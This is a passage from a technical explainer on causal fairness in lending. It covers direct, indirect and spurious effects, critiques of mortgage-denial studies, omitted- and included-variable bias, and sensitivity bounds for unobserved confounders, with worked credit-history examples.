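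Their 2023 paper adds a limit on permitted paths. Suppose the bank may use all of its mediators, and these raise immigrant workers' actual default rate by two points. The model may then raise their scores by two points through the mediators, so Plečko and Bareinboim would regard the three points in the table as one too many. The rule leads to equal average scores for both groups if no path is permitted as a business necessity, and to equal default rates across groups among people with the same score if every path is. A lender can therefore treat these two familiar statistical standards, which usually conflict, as the ends of a scale.

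In several cases, causal definitions of fairness do not match the law. American lenders cannot legally use race as an input to a default model, so race has no direct effect on the score. But a bank can still choose a proxy in order to exclude a racial group. This is disparate treatment, yet it appears in the causal analysis only as an indirect or spurious effect, because these effects describe paths through a graph and do not measure the lender's intent.

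When people make the decisions, the opposite error is possible, because the direct effect includes everything that the recorded mediators do not explain. Plečko and Bareinboim apply their procedure to 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 and treat it as evidence of disparate treatment. Their mediators cover family status, education and work. If the data did not record career breaks, for example, any pay that women lost through those breaks would count as part of the direct effect. The estimate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that employers treated women differently because of their sex.

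Some mediators are the lender's own decisions. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, point out that most fairness studies treat the size and length of a loan as facts about the applicant, although the bank helps to set them. They instead compare the terms each borrower received with the terms the same borrower would have received in another group, and estimate how the difference affects repayment. They report signs of such disparities in four widely used lending datasets. If the bank gives immigrant workers shorter loans, their monthly payments rise and more of them may default. Treating loan terms as a business necessity would then excuse the bank for a default risk it helped create.

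A list of permitted variables is also cruder than the legal test. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the indirect effect does not distinguish fair paths from unfair ones, so an analyst has to divide it further. Even after that division, the list does not compare the lender's scoring method with alternatives. A court could accept credit history as an input and still find against the lender because another way of scoring thin files would predict as well with less harm.

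### A study of New York mortgage denials

In March 2026, Rajamanickam, a vice-president at a New York credit union, tried to separate the effects in real lending data. The study covers 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. After adjusting for characteristics of the census tract, Rajamanickam estimated a gap of 7.9 points.

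The study's direct effect differs slightly from the one defined above. Rajamanickam gives Black and white applicants finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar tracts, and compares the resulting denial rates. To calculate the indirect effect, Rajamanickam treats everyone as Black and compares the denial rate when finances are drawn from Black applicants with the rate when they are drawn from white applicants.

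About 77% of the gap, or 6.1 points, runs through the mediators: 2.4 points through the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 through credit scores, 1.4 through income and 0.7 through the loan-to-value ratio. The other 23%, or 1.9 points, is direct. Rajamanickam concludes that ending direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap in place.

The estimate of the direct effect is imprecise even if every assumption holds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, or from almost none of the gap to nearly half of it.

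The assumptions are also doubtful. One is that race and the mediators have no unrecorded common cause among applicants from similar tracts. Parents could be such a cause, because they pass on both race and wealth. A Black applicant and a white applicant from the same tract may have had very different help with a deposit, which changes the loan-to-value ratio. The assumption would be easier to defend if an analyst counted inherited wealth as one of the ways race affects finances. Rajamanickam's graph instead treats inherited wealth as a separate unrecorded cause, which the method allows only if it is unrelated to race within similar tracts, and that seems very unlikely.

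Rajamanickam also says that the method tolerates unrecorded causes that affect both the mediators and the lender's decision. The proof does not support this, because it assumes that the denial rate among people with a given level of debt is the rate that would result if everyone had that level of debt. These rates differ if family wealth both keeps debts low and reassures the lender. If Black applicants have smaller savings than white applicants with the same income and debts, and lenders deny more of them for that reason, the calculation would count the additional denials as a direct effect of race.

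For similar reasons, the claim that 1.9 points is a lower bound on direct discrimination is hard to accept. The direct effect is the difference between two denial rates. Rajamanickam argues that the rate for applicants treated as Black would be higher under the standard definition, but by the same argument the rate for applicants treated as white would also be higher, so the difference could be larger or smaller.

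Public mortgage records do not contain credit scores, so Rajamanickam infers a score band from the interest rate if the lender made the loan, and from the stated reason for denial if it did not. The supposed mediator therefore depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain. If lenders charged Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same credit, the method would give the Black borrowers lower scores and could disguise this discrimination by counting some of the resulting gap as an indirect effect. Rajamanickam describes the errors in the inferred scores as random noise that probably makes the indirect effect look too small, but they are not random, because they depend on the lender's decision.

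The study tests how much hidden confounding would overturn the direct effect. An unrecorded factor could explain the effect away if it were associated with both race and denial, with a risk ratio of 1.68 for each. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the same formula gives only about 1.1. Family wealth could plausibly be associated that strongly with both.

Finances likely account for a good part of the gap, since the Black applicants had incomes $61,000 lower on average, more debt relative to income and smaller deposits. But the data cannot support a split as exact as 77 to 23.

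### Whether race can be a cause

All of these definitions compare people with themselves in another group, but it is not obvious what that means for race. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) connects this difficulty with the statisticians' saying "no causation without manipulation". Anyone who claims that race caused a denial should be able to explain what changing the applicant's race would involve. Changing only skin colour leaves out most of the ways race affects a credit file, but also changing the applicant's parents, schools and neighbourhoods leaves little of the original applicant to compare.

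Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu go further, arguing that many features shown in causal graphs as effects of race or sex are part of what it is to belong to the group. On this view, an analyst cannot change someone's race while holding those features fixed, just as one cannot turn a square into a triangle while keeping its four sides.

A common reply is to study perceived race instead. Researchers have sent employers matching job applications under different names, and could do the same with loan officers. This gives the direct effect a clear meaning when a person makes the decision. It doesn't help much with an automated model, which doesn't perceive the applicant and, in the United States, doesn't have race as an input.

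For indirect effects, a better reply is to imagine changing applicants' finances rather than their race. Part of Rajamanickam's calculation can be understood as estimating how many fewer Black applicants lenders would deny if Black applicants had debts and incomes like those of white applicants. This estimate still depends on assumptions about how debts affect denials. Read this way, the calculation does not show that race caused the difference in debts.

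Counterfactuals are easier to define for immigrant status, because people become immigrant workers through particular events, such as a move or a visa decision, and an analyst can describe what would have happened without those events. The analyst has to specify the alternative, since a worker who had gained citizenship last year would have a very different credit file from one who had been born in the country.

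### Whether causal constraints make everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues also raise a practical objection. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a policy that satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness almost always has an available alternative that every decision-maker they consider would prefer. These decision-makers all want good outcomes and none dislikes diversity, but they value it to different degrees. Applicants are not among them, so the result does not imply that every applicant would be worse off.

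The main example is a college that chooses among 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. The best policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of admission. Other policies would produce more graduates and admit more students from the disadvantaged group.

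Counterfactual fairness requires the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted to equal the average chance of all the people that applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the maximum chance. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too, so admission becomes a lottery. For a bank, the equivalent would be to approve a fixed share of applicants at random, regardless of their files.

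The lottery result depends on two strong conditions. The constraint must hold for every combination of recorded features, and changing someone's group must be able to lead to any test score. If belonging to the disadvantaged group lowered every score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the constraint by lowering that group's cutoff by that amount. Limits on average direct, indirect and spurious effects also don't force a lottery, though Nilforoshan and colleagues expect policies that meet these limits to still be worse than the alternatives in most cases. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't answer the objection, because a policy very close to an inferior one is usually inferior too.

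The objection is somewhat weaker for American lenders because Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the best policies set a separate cutoff for each group, which lenders may not do by race. A constrained model may still be worse than some lawful alternative, but the theorem does not prove that such an alternative exists.

The objection also assumes that the decision-makers are pursuing the right goal. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that the goal itself can be unfair. If prejudice in hiring causes some immigrant workers to default, a bank that minimises defaults will turn people away because of that prejudice. Someone who thinks this is wrong will accept some extra defaults to avoid it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds that causal fairness almost always involves such a trade-off. This reply to the objection is weaker when the constraint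 also leaves fewer immigrant workers with loans, the outcome that most worries Nilforoshan and colleagues.

Some researchers would prefer to drop the constraint and include the concern for disadvantaged groups in the lender's goal, for instance by adding a bonus for each loan to an underserved borrower. The lender would then have to choose the size of the bonus and estimate how each decision affects borrowers. As a compromise, *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes checking that people are no worse off than under some baseline treatment. In the paper's college example, many of the best policies pass this check perfectly. To use it, a lender would need to know how applicants fare after a rejection, which its own records do not show.

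## Why controlling for recorded features can leave or create bias

Analysts who suspect a default model of unfairness usually control for income, debts and credit history. They compare applicants who match on these features and attribute any remaining gap to group membership. This leaves bias when the groups also differ in something nobody recorded. Controlling for a feature can also create a gap where there was none.

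### One missing variable

Suppose an applicant's chance of default, Y, depends on two things: whether the applicant is an immigrant worker (A = 1) or a national (A = 0), and whether the applicant's family could cover a few missed payments (U = 1) or not (U = 0). In a linear model,

$$Y = \alpha + \beta A + \delta U + \varepsilon,$$

where β is the effect of immigrant status, δ is the effect of family help, and ε is chance variation unrelated to either. A bank that recorded both variables could estimate β with a regression. A bank that never recorded U can only compare the average default rates of the two groups. Averaging the equation within each group and subtracting gives

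$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = \beta + \delta\gamma, \qquad \gamma = E[U \mid A=1] - E[U \mid A=0].$$

The extra term, δγ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by the difference in that variable between the groups.

Suppose immigrant status has no effect on default (β = 0) and family help cuts the default rate by 10 percentage points. If 30% of immigrant workers and 50% of nationals have families who can help, the bias is −10 × −0.2 = 2 points, and the bank will wrongly conclude that immigrant status adds two points of risk. If visa rules favour people with money, so that 70% of immigrant workers have such families, the bias is −2 points and immigrant workers look safer than they would if the groups had equal help. The sign of the bias depends on which group has more family help, and the bank has no data on that.

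Adding a control changes γ. The bank now compares immigrant workers with nationals who share the recorded feature, so the relevant difference in family help is the one among those people. Controlling for neighbourhood might shrink that difference, because rich families tend to live near each other. But a control won't necessarily make the groups more alike in U, and some controls make them less alike.

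### A control that creates bias

In another invented example, A is immigrant status and U is family wealth. Half of all applicants are immigrant workers, and half of each group come from wealthy families, so A and U are independent. Applicants from wealthy families default 5% of the time and other applicants 15%, whatever their immigrant status, so immigrants and non-immigrants both default at a rate of 10%.

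Credit history is thin only for immigrant workers without family wealth. A wealthy newcomer can get a first credit card by putting down a deposit, and nationals have had accounts since they were 18. Everyone else has a clean history.

| Applicants (25% each) | Credit history | True default rate | Score from history alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant workers, no family wealth | Thin | 15% | 15% |
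| Immigrant workers, family wealth | Clean | 5% | 8.3% |
| Nationals, no family wealth | Clean | 15% | 8.3% |
| Nationals, family wealth | Clean | 5% | 8.3% |

A model that uses only credit history gives thin files a score of 15% and clean files 8.3%, the average of 5, 15 and 5. Both scores match the actual default rate for that kind of file. Immigrant workers and nationals are equally likely to repay, but immigrant workers get an average score of 11.7% and nationals 8.3%.

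Controlling for credit history introduces bias here. Immigrant workers with clean histories all have family wealth, so 5% of them default. Among nationals with clean histories, only half have family wealth, so the group's default rate is 10%. An analyst who compared people with clean histories would conclude that immigrant status reduces the risk of default by five percentage points, when it has no effect. The formula gives the same bias of −5, since δ is −10 and γ among clean histories is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the control, γ is zero and a plain comparison of the groups correctly shows no effect.

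Credit history is a collider, which means that two other variables both affect it. Among people with the same value of a collider, you can infer something about one cause from the other. Here, you can infer from a clean history that an immigrant worker's family is wealthy, but you can't infer anything about the wealth of a national's family.

Credit history is also a mediator, so the 3.3-point gap in scores is an indirect effect of immigrant status, which has no matching effect on default. The bank could still truthfully say that applicants with thin files default more often, and that might satisfy the lenient American test of business need.

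Adding immigrant status to the model would remove the gap. The scores would become 15% for immigrant workers with thin histories, 5% for immigrant workers with clean histories and 10% for all nationals, so each group would average 10%. American lenders may consider immigration status, but they could not fix a racial gap by adding race to the model.

### Choosing controls for a discrimination test

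The standard statistical test for discrimination is a regression of lending decisions on race and other recorded features. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain how a missing variable can distort the result. If loan officers look at payment history, which is correlated with race but absent from the analyst's data, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They consider this normal, since analysts can rarely measure everything that goes into a decision.

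Controlling for every available feature can hide discrimination, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. In his example, *Griggs*, controlling for high-school diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap in hiring, but the company's diploma requirement was the practice being challenged in court. Controlling for neighbourhood would likewise hide redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

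It is often unclear which features to leave out. A ZIP code can be a proxy for race in a segregated city, but it can also carry legitimate information about risk. Ayres proposed keeping doubtful features in the regression but capping their weight at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues point out that any particular cap is hard to defend.

The difficulty is extreme with a default model because the model calculates its score from recorded features. Once an analyst controls for all of them, no gap between groups can remain, however much the model disadvantages one of them. Suppose the bank in the coin example rejects everyone with a score above 12%. It turns away half of the immigrant workers and none of the nationals. Yet among applicants with the same credit history, the gap in approvals is zero.

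In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose risk-adjusted regression, which avoids having to choose which features to control for. The analyst first uses all the available data to estimate each person's risk, then compares decisions across groups while controlling only for that estimate. A feature therefore affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Finally, the analyst checks how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result.

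They tested it on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, where the decision was whether to frisk someone and the risk was that the person had a weapon. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones, by 13 to 14 percentage points. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Controlling for risk alone gave a gap of about 15 points, larger than the raw gap, because the white pedestrians they stopped were on average more likely to be armed. The recorded features included items such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

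This seems the right approach for disparate impact, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. In the coin example, an analyst who estimates risk from immigrant status and credit history gets 15% for every rejected applicant and 5% or 10% for every approved one, so the bank's decisions appear to follow risk. An analyst who could also see family wealth would find that the bank had approved nationals with a 15% risk while rejecting immigrant workers with the same risk. In lending, the selective labels problem can also distort the estimates.

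### Mortgage denials from 1990 to 2019

Mortgage researchers have long studied how a racial gap in loan denials changes as the data improve. In 1990, American lenders began reporting the race and income of everyone who applied for a home loan. In Boston, they denied Black and Hispanic applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the figures left out credit histories, down payments and other factors they consider.

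Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, tested that objection at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about each application, covering every Black and Hispanic applicant and a random sample of white ones, which yielded 3,062 usable applications. The lenders were partly right, since minority applicants had weaker credit histories and borrowed more relative to the value of the home. With the new controls, the ratio of minority to white denial rates fell from 2.7 to about 1.6. A minority applicant with the average white applicant's finances would have had a 17% chance of denial, compared with 11% for white applicants, which reduced the gap from about 20 percentage points to 6.

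Better data sometimes raised the estimated effect of race, as when Munnell and colleagues added a separate control for each of more than 500 census tracts. One explanation they give is that buying in areas with large minority populations hurt white applicants relatively more, since lenders denied 16% of them there instead of 10%. If so, a model that ignored location would have understated the effect of race, because the white denial rate would have included the effect of location.

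Munnell and colleagues also controlled for whether an insurer had refused the applicant private mortgage insurance, which could have hidden discrimination. Buyers with small down payments usually needed this insurance, and lenders almost always denied applicants whom insurers had refused. If insurers discriminated, the control would remove some of the resulting harm from the estimate for race. The researchers kept it because they wanted to isolate what lenders did, and reported that dropping it made little difference to the estimate.

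Critics said the study still omitted variables, used the wrong model and contained data errors. Browne's detailed reply, *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, reports that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after changes to meet some of the strongest critics' concerns.

Nearly three decades later, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied the same question using almost nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. They had confidential data on credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the software that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration use to assess loans. The table gives differences in denial rates relative to white applicants, in percentage points.

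| Controls | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also credit score, debts, income, loan details, county and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The controls remove more than three-quarters of the gap for Black applicants, but the first control nearly doubles the gap for Asian applicants. The software recommended denial slightly less often for Asian applicants than for white applicants, so treating its recommendation as a measure of risk makes their higher denial rate harder to explain.

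The remaining two-point gap could reflect discrimination or another missing variable. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on the software's recommendations. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, so if the recorded controls captured everything it uses, no racial gap should remain. A gap of 1.5 points remained for Black applicants, which must come from information that the software has and the researchers don't, such as cash reserves. An analyst who didn't know how the software worked could easily have mistaken those 1.5 points for disparate treatment.

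The regression on lenders' decisions already controls for the software's recommendation, so subtracting 1.5 from 2.0 does not give a measure of discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues argue that some lenders apply tougher standards than the software, and that these standards also cover the unrecorded factors. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants with given finances. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points in the least strict third. Stricter lenders also had fewer delinquent loans than their borrowers' recorded finances would predict, which suggests that the extra standards identify real risk.

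For Black applicants this is fairly persuasive, though strict lenders might also give underwriters more discretion, which they might use unevenly. It is less persuasive for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the test on the software found almost no unrecorded difference between them and white applicants. Lenders often attributed those unexplained denials to incomplete applications or to information they couldn't verify. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black and Asian borrowers were less satisfied with their lenders. If lenders give minority applicants less help with their forms, the included-variable problem arises again, because "incomplete application" is then partly a result of unequal treatment, and controlling for it would hide that treatment.

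Bhutta and colleagues compare their estimates with the gap of about eight points in the 1996 version of the Boston study, and attribute most of the decline to better compliance with fair lending law. They measure only disparate treatment, so a low credit score counts as an explanation for a denial even if discrimination by an employer helped cause it. A strict lending standard also counts, even if a court might find it unjustified.

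Missing credit data can explain much larger estimates. Bhutta and colleagues cite two recent studies that did not control for credit scores and found gaps of 7 to 10 points.

### Errors in both directions

In the mortgage studies, people made the final decisions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. Unusually, they had access to every feature the platform's model uses. Their main data cover 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019.

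They began with profits, following the economist Gary Becker's test. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Comparing default rates would be less informative. A lender that judged everyone's risk perfectly and accepted all applicants with a default risk below 10% would still see different default rates if one group had more members just under the cutoff.

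Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their actual risk would justify, relative to the other groups. The platform's policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans can't explain this result, because its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest.

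To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained their own default model on the platform's features, without race or gender. It predicted risk accurately on average for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform had not shared its own risk score, so they also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, so the platform's model probably makes the same errors.

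A second model that included race and gender corrected them, but it was hardly any better at ranking borrowers. The probability that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.667, up from 0.665. A lender who looked only at that figure could miss how much the choice of model affects applicants. Coots and colleagues estimate that switching models would lower approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers.

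The omitted-variable formula explains how one model can err in both directions. Among people with identical files, the error for a group depends on how that group differs in what the file omits. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to financial help from friends and family could be one such factor, though they cannot identify the cause. In the coin example, a missing variable of the same kind made immigrant workers look riskier than they were. At the platform, missing information made Black borrowers look safer than they were, while the blind model overstated women's risk. A regulator therefore cannot assume that blind models always err in the same direction for disadvantaged groups.

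The platform inferred race and gender from names and other data, and errors in those guesses may cause the estimates to understate the true disparities. The usual method of inferring race also relies on addresses, so part of the racial disparity in the second model could reflect where borrowers live. About 15% of borrowers had no inferred race. The test covers only the prices of loans the platform made, so it would miss a lender that unfairly rejected Black applicants but charged those it approved correctly.

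Accurate prices can also be unfair under some definitions. Coots and colleagues use the standard of equal prices for equal creditworthiness. If Black borrowers have less family help because of past discrimination, lenders following this standard would charge them more as a result, which would violate counterfactual fairness.

### Fitting with race and averaging it out

Leaving race out of a model is itself a way of omitting a variable. Suppose the full model is

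$$f = \alpha + \beta A + \theta X,$$

where A is now race and X is a recorded feature, such as a thin credit history. If the lender drops A and fits the model again, the weight on X changes from θ to θ + βλ, where λ is the difference in the share of the group between people who have the feature and people who don't. The extra βλ is a proxy effect. X now gets credit or blame for what it reveals about race.

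Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove it. The lender fits the model with race included, so that θ describes differences between people of the same race. When it scores new applicants, it gives everyone the same value for race, namely the average. The score becomes

$$f^{*} = \alpha + \beta \bar{A} + \theta X,$$

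and two applicants with the same file always get the same result. A machine-learning model may have no single weight for race, but the lender can run each file through the model once for every racial group and average the predictions by the groups' shares of the population.

Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They found that it can remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model that excludes every contentious variable. The method's main attraction for lenders is that they could keep ZIP codes or credit scores and remove only the part of their weight that comes from race.

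The method can widen the gap between groups. In the coin example, fitting with immigrant status gives a thin history a weight of 10 points, compared with 6.7 in the model that uses history alone, where the proxy effect had favoured immigrant workers. After averaging, clean files score 7.5% and thin files 17.5%, so immigrant workers average 12.5% and nationals 7.5%. The gap grows from 3.3 points to 5, although both groups actually default at the same rate.

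The 17.5% is also partly an extrapolation. It is the average of 15% for immigrant workers with thin histories and 20% for nationals with thin histories, but the data include no nationals with thin histories. The 20% comes from the linear model's assumption that a thin history adds the same risk in both groups. Real lenders will have at least a few people in most combinations of group and feature, but where one group rarely has a feature, the averaged score will depend heavily on the form of the model.

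At the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, averaging would probably have made the errors for Black borrowers larger. Their second model, which removed those errors, used each borrower's inferred race when scoring. Averaging gives everyone the same value for race and also removes any information about race that the other features supplied. If being Black adds to predicted risk in the full model, removing that information lowers Black borrowers' predicted risk further below their actual default rate. Preventing features from standing in for race can therefore conflict with making scores accurate on average for each race.

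In practice, a lender first needs to know or estimate the race of past borrowers, and the law may not let it use this information in training. In the *Iowa Law Review*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list two separate remedies for discrimination by proxy, which are requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables and requiring them to collect data on protected groups. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market would find it hard to build such models without collecting that data.

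Even with perfect data on race, the weight on X can be wrong because other variables are missing. In the coin example, the 10 points that the full model assigns to a thin history are really the effect of family wealth. A bank that recorded family wealth would give a thin history no weight, and both groups would average 10%. A bank without that record can't calculate the correction, but it may know enough about families' finances to put an upper limit on it.

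## Bounding unfairness when a confounder is unobserved

A bank that never recorded its applicants' race or family wealth cannot remove the influence of either from its estimates of unfairness. But if it assumes a limit on the missing variable's influence, it can calculate how wrong an estimate could be, which gives a range of possible unfairness.

### A limit on the odds

Suppose 20% of the applicants in some trade are immigrant workers. The odds that an applicant is an immigrant worker are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the bank also knew each applicant's race, it could calculate separate odds for each racial group, and some would be higher than 0.25 and others lower. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, assumes that knowing the unobserved confounder would multiply or divide the odds by at most Γ. Schröder and colleagues write it as

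$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi(z)}{1-\pi(z)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi(z,u)}{\pi(z,u)} \le \Gamma.$$

Here π(z) is the share of immigrant workers among applicants with the recorded background z, such as their trade, and π(z,u) is the share among those who also have the value u of the unobserved confounder. If Γ is 1, knowing the confounder adds no information about immigrant status, so it cannot distort the comparison. If Γ is 2, the odds in every racial group must lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so between 11% and 33% of each group's applicants are immigrant workers.

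The model puts no limit on how strongly the confounder affects credit history, so race could determine it entirely. This makes the resulting range safe, but wider than it would be if the bank could also limit this effect.

The original model handles only two groups and simple average effects. Schröder and colleagues therefore use a generalised form, which Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel introduced in 2023. It compares how common each value of U is among people with status a and among everyone with the same recorded background:

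$$\frac{1}{(1-\Gamma)\,q+\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(u \mid z,a)}{P(u \mid z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\Gamma^{-1})\,q+\Gamma^{-1}}.$$

The analyst chooses q, a weight between 0 and 1. Setting q to P(a | z), the share of applicants with status a given z, recovers the limit on the odds. Setting q to 0 gives a version for continuous attributes such as age.

This form also shows how to calculate a range. The bank knows the credit histories of actual immigrant workers, but their racial mix may differ from that of applicants in general. To find out what histories all applicants would have as immigrant workers, the bank would need to reweight the actual immigrant workers to match the racial mix of all applicants. Without data on race, it doesn't know the weights. Under the model, however, each weight lies between (1 − 1/Γ)q + 1/Γ and (1 − Γ)q + Γ, and the weights must average 1.

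### Credit histories at Γ = 2

This example covers applicants in a single trade, so there is no recorded background left to adjust for. As before, 20% are immigrant workers. Among them, 60% have clean credit histories, compared with 80% of nationals, and the rest of both groups have thin histories. The default model uses only credit history and predicts a risk of 0.05 for a clean history and 0.20 for a thin one. The average predicted risk is therefore 0.11 for immigrant workers and 0.08 for nationals. If nothing is missing from the data, immigrant status causes the whole gap of 0.03 through credit history.

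Now suppose an unobserved confounder affects both immigrant status and credit history, with Γ = 2. The bank needs to know what share of applicants would have clean credit histories if they were all immigrant workers, and what share would if they were all nationals.

1. For immigrant workers, q is 0.2, so the weights lie between 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 and −1 × 0.2 + 2 = 1.8.
2. The share of clean histories is highest when thin ones get the lowest weight. Thin histories then make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.76 clean. The share is lowest when clean ones get the lowest weight, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
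3. For nationals, q is 0.8, so the weights lie between 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9 and −1 × 0.8 + 2 = 1.2.
4. The highest share of clean histories is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The lowest comes from giving thin histories the highest weight, which leaves 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.76. (Giving clean histories the lowest weight would push the weight on thin ones to 1.4, above the limit.)
5. A thin history adds 0.15 to the score, so the gap is 0.15 times the difference between the two shares. Its smallest value is 0.15 × (0.76 − 0.76) = 0, and its largest is 0.15 × (0.82 − 0.36) = 0.069.

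Immigrant status might therefore add anywhere from 0 to 6.9 points to the average score. Γ = 2 is the breakdown level, the smallest amount of confounding at which the effect could be zero. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Γ | Clean histories if all were immigrant workers | Clean histories if all were nationals | Gap in scores, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 3.0 |
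| 1.2 | 54% to 65% | 79% to 81% | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 44% to 71% | 78% to 81% | 1.1 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 36% to 76% | 76% to 82% | 0 to 6.9 |
| 3 | 28% to 81% | 72% to 83% | −1.4 to 8.2 |
| No limit | 12% to 92% | 64% to 84% | −4.2 to 10.8 |

The effect could be zero at Γ = 2. Suppose one racial group makes up two-thirds of immigrant workers and one-third of nationals. In that group 60% have thin histories, wherever they were born, and nobody outside it does. Then 40% of immigrant workers and 20% of nationals have thin histories, exactly as in the bank's records, even though moving country has no effect on whether someone has a thin history. A third of the group's members are immigrant workers, compared with a ninth of everyone else, so the odds of being an immigrant worker are 0.5 in the group and 0.125 outside it, which are the upper and lower limits under Γ = 2.

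Race also explained the whole difference in the earlier example of thin credit histories, where the racial group made up 70% of immigrant workers and 20% of nationals. If 20% of applicants are immigrant workers, that example requires Γ = 3.5. The required Γ is higher there because race had a weaker effect on credit history, with a difference of 40 points between racial groups compared with 60 here. The breakdown level is 2 because the model doesn't limit how strongly the confounder can affect credit history.

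These ranges are also calculated as if the bank's percentages were exact. If the 60% came from only 200 immigrant workers, it could be off by 7 points, so the bank would have to widen the range.

### From one intervention to nested counterfactuals

The example hypothetically gives every applicant the same status. Schröder and colleagues want to limit more specific effects, which concern people who are immigrant workers. Some of these effects involve changing a person's status for one purpose but not for another, as when the bank changes the status column but keeps the file. Such a quantity is a nested counterfactual. Sensitivity models limit only what happens under a single intervention, so Schröder and colleagues first split each nested counterfactual into parts that the bank can estimate and parts that involve one intervention.

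The split uses the fact that nationals already show what their own histories are like as nationals. Write M_n for the credit history a person would have as a national. The share of all applicants who would have history m as nationals is an average over the two groups:

$$P(m \mid \mathrm{do}(n)) = P(n)\,P(m \mid n) + P(i)\,P(M_n = m \mid i).$$

The notation do(n) means that everyone becomes a national. The first term on the right comes straight from the bank's records. The last one is the counterfactual the bank wants, namely the histories that immigrant workers would have had as nationals. Rearranging gives

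$$P(M_n = m \mid i) = \frac{P(m \mid \mathrm{do}(n)) - P(n)\,P(m \mid n)}{P(i)}.$$

The sensitivity model bounds the only unknown term on the right. At Γ = 2, between 0.76 and 0.82 of all applicants would have clean histories if all were nationals. Actual nationals with clean histories make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of all applicants, so between (0.76 − 0.64)/0.2 = 60% and (0.82 − 0.64)/0.2 = 90% of immigrant workers would have clean histories as nationals. In fact, 60% of them have clean histories. The indirect effect on immigrant workers therefore lies between 0 and 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

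The spurious effect accounts for the rest of the 3-point gap, so it is 3 points if the indirect effect is zero and −1.5 points if the indirect effect is 4.5 points. A bank that learned more about one effect would therefore learn more about the other.

For the general case, Schröder and colleagues prove that each of the three effects can be written as a sum of single-intervention terms and a term that the data determine. The upper bound uses the highest possible value of every term the formula adds and the lowest of every term it subtracts. The lower bound does the reverse. With several trades, the bank calculates the terms within each trade and averages them, weighting each trade by its share of applicants.

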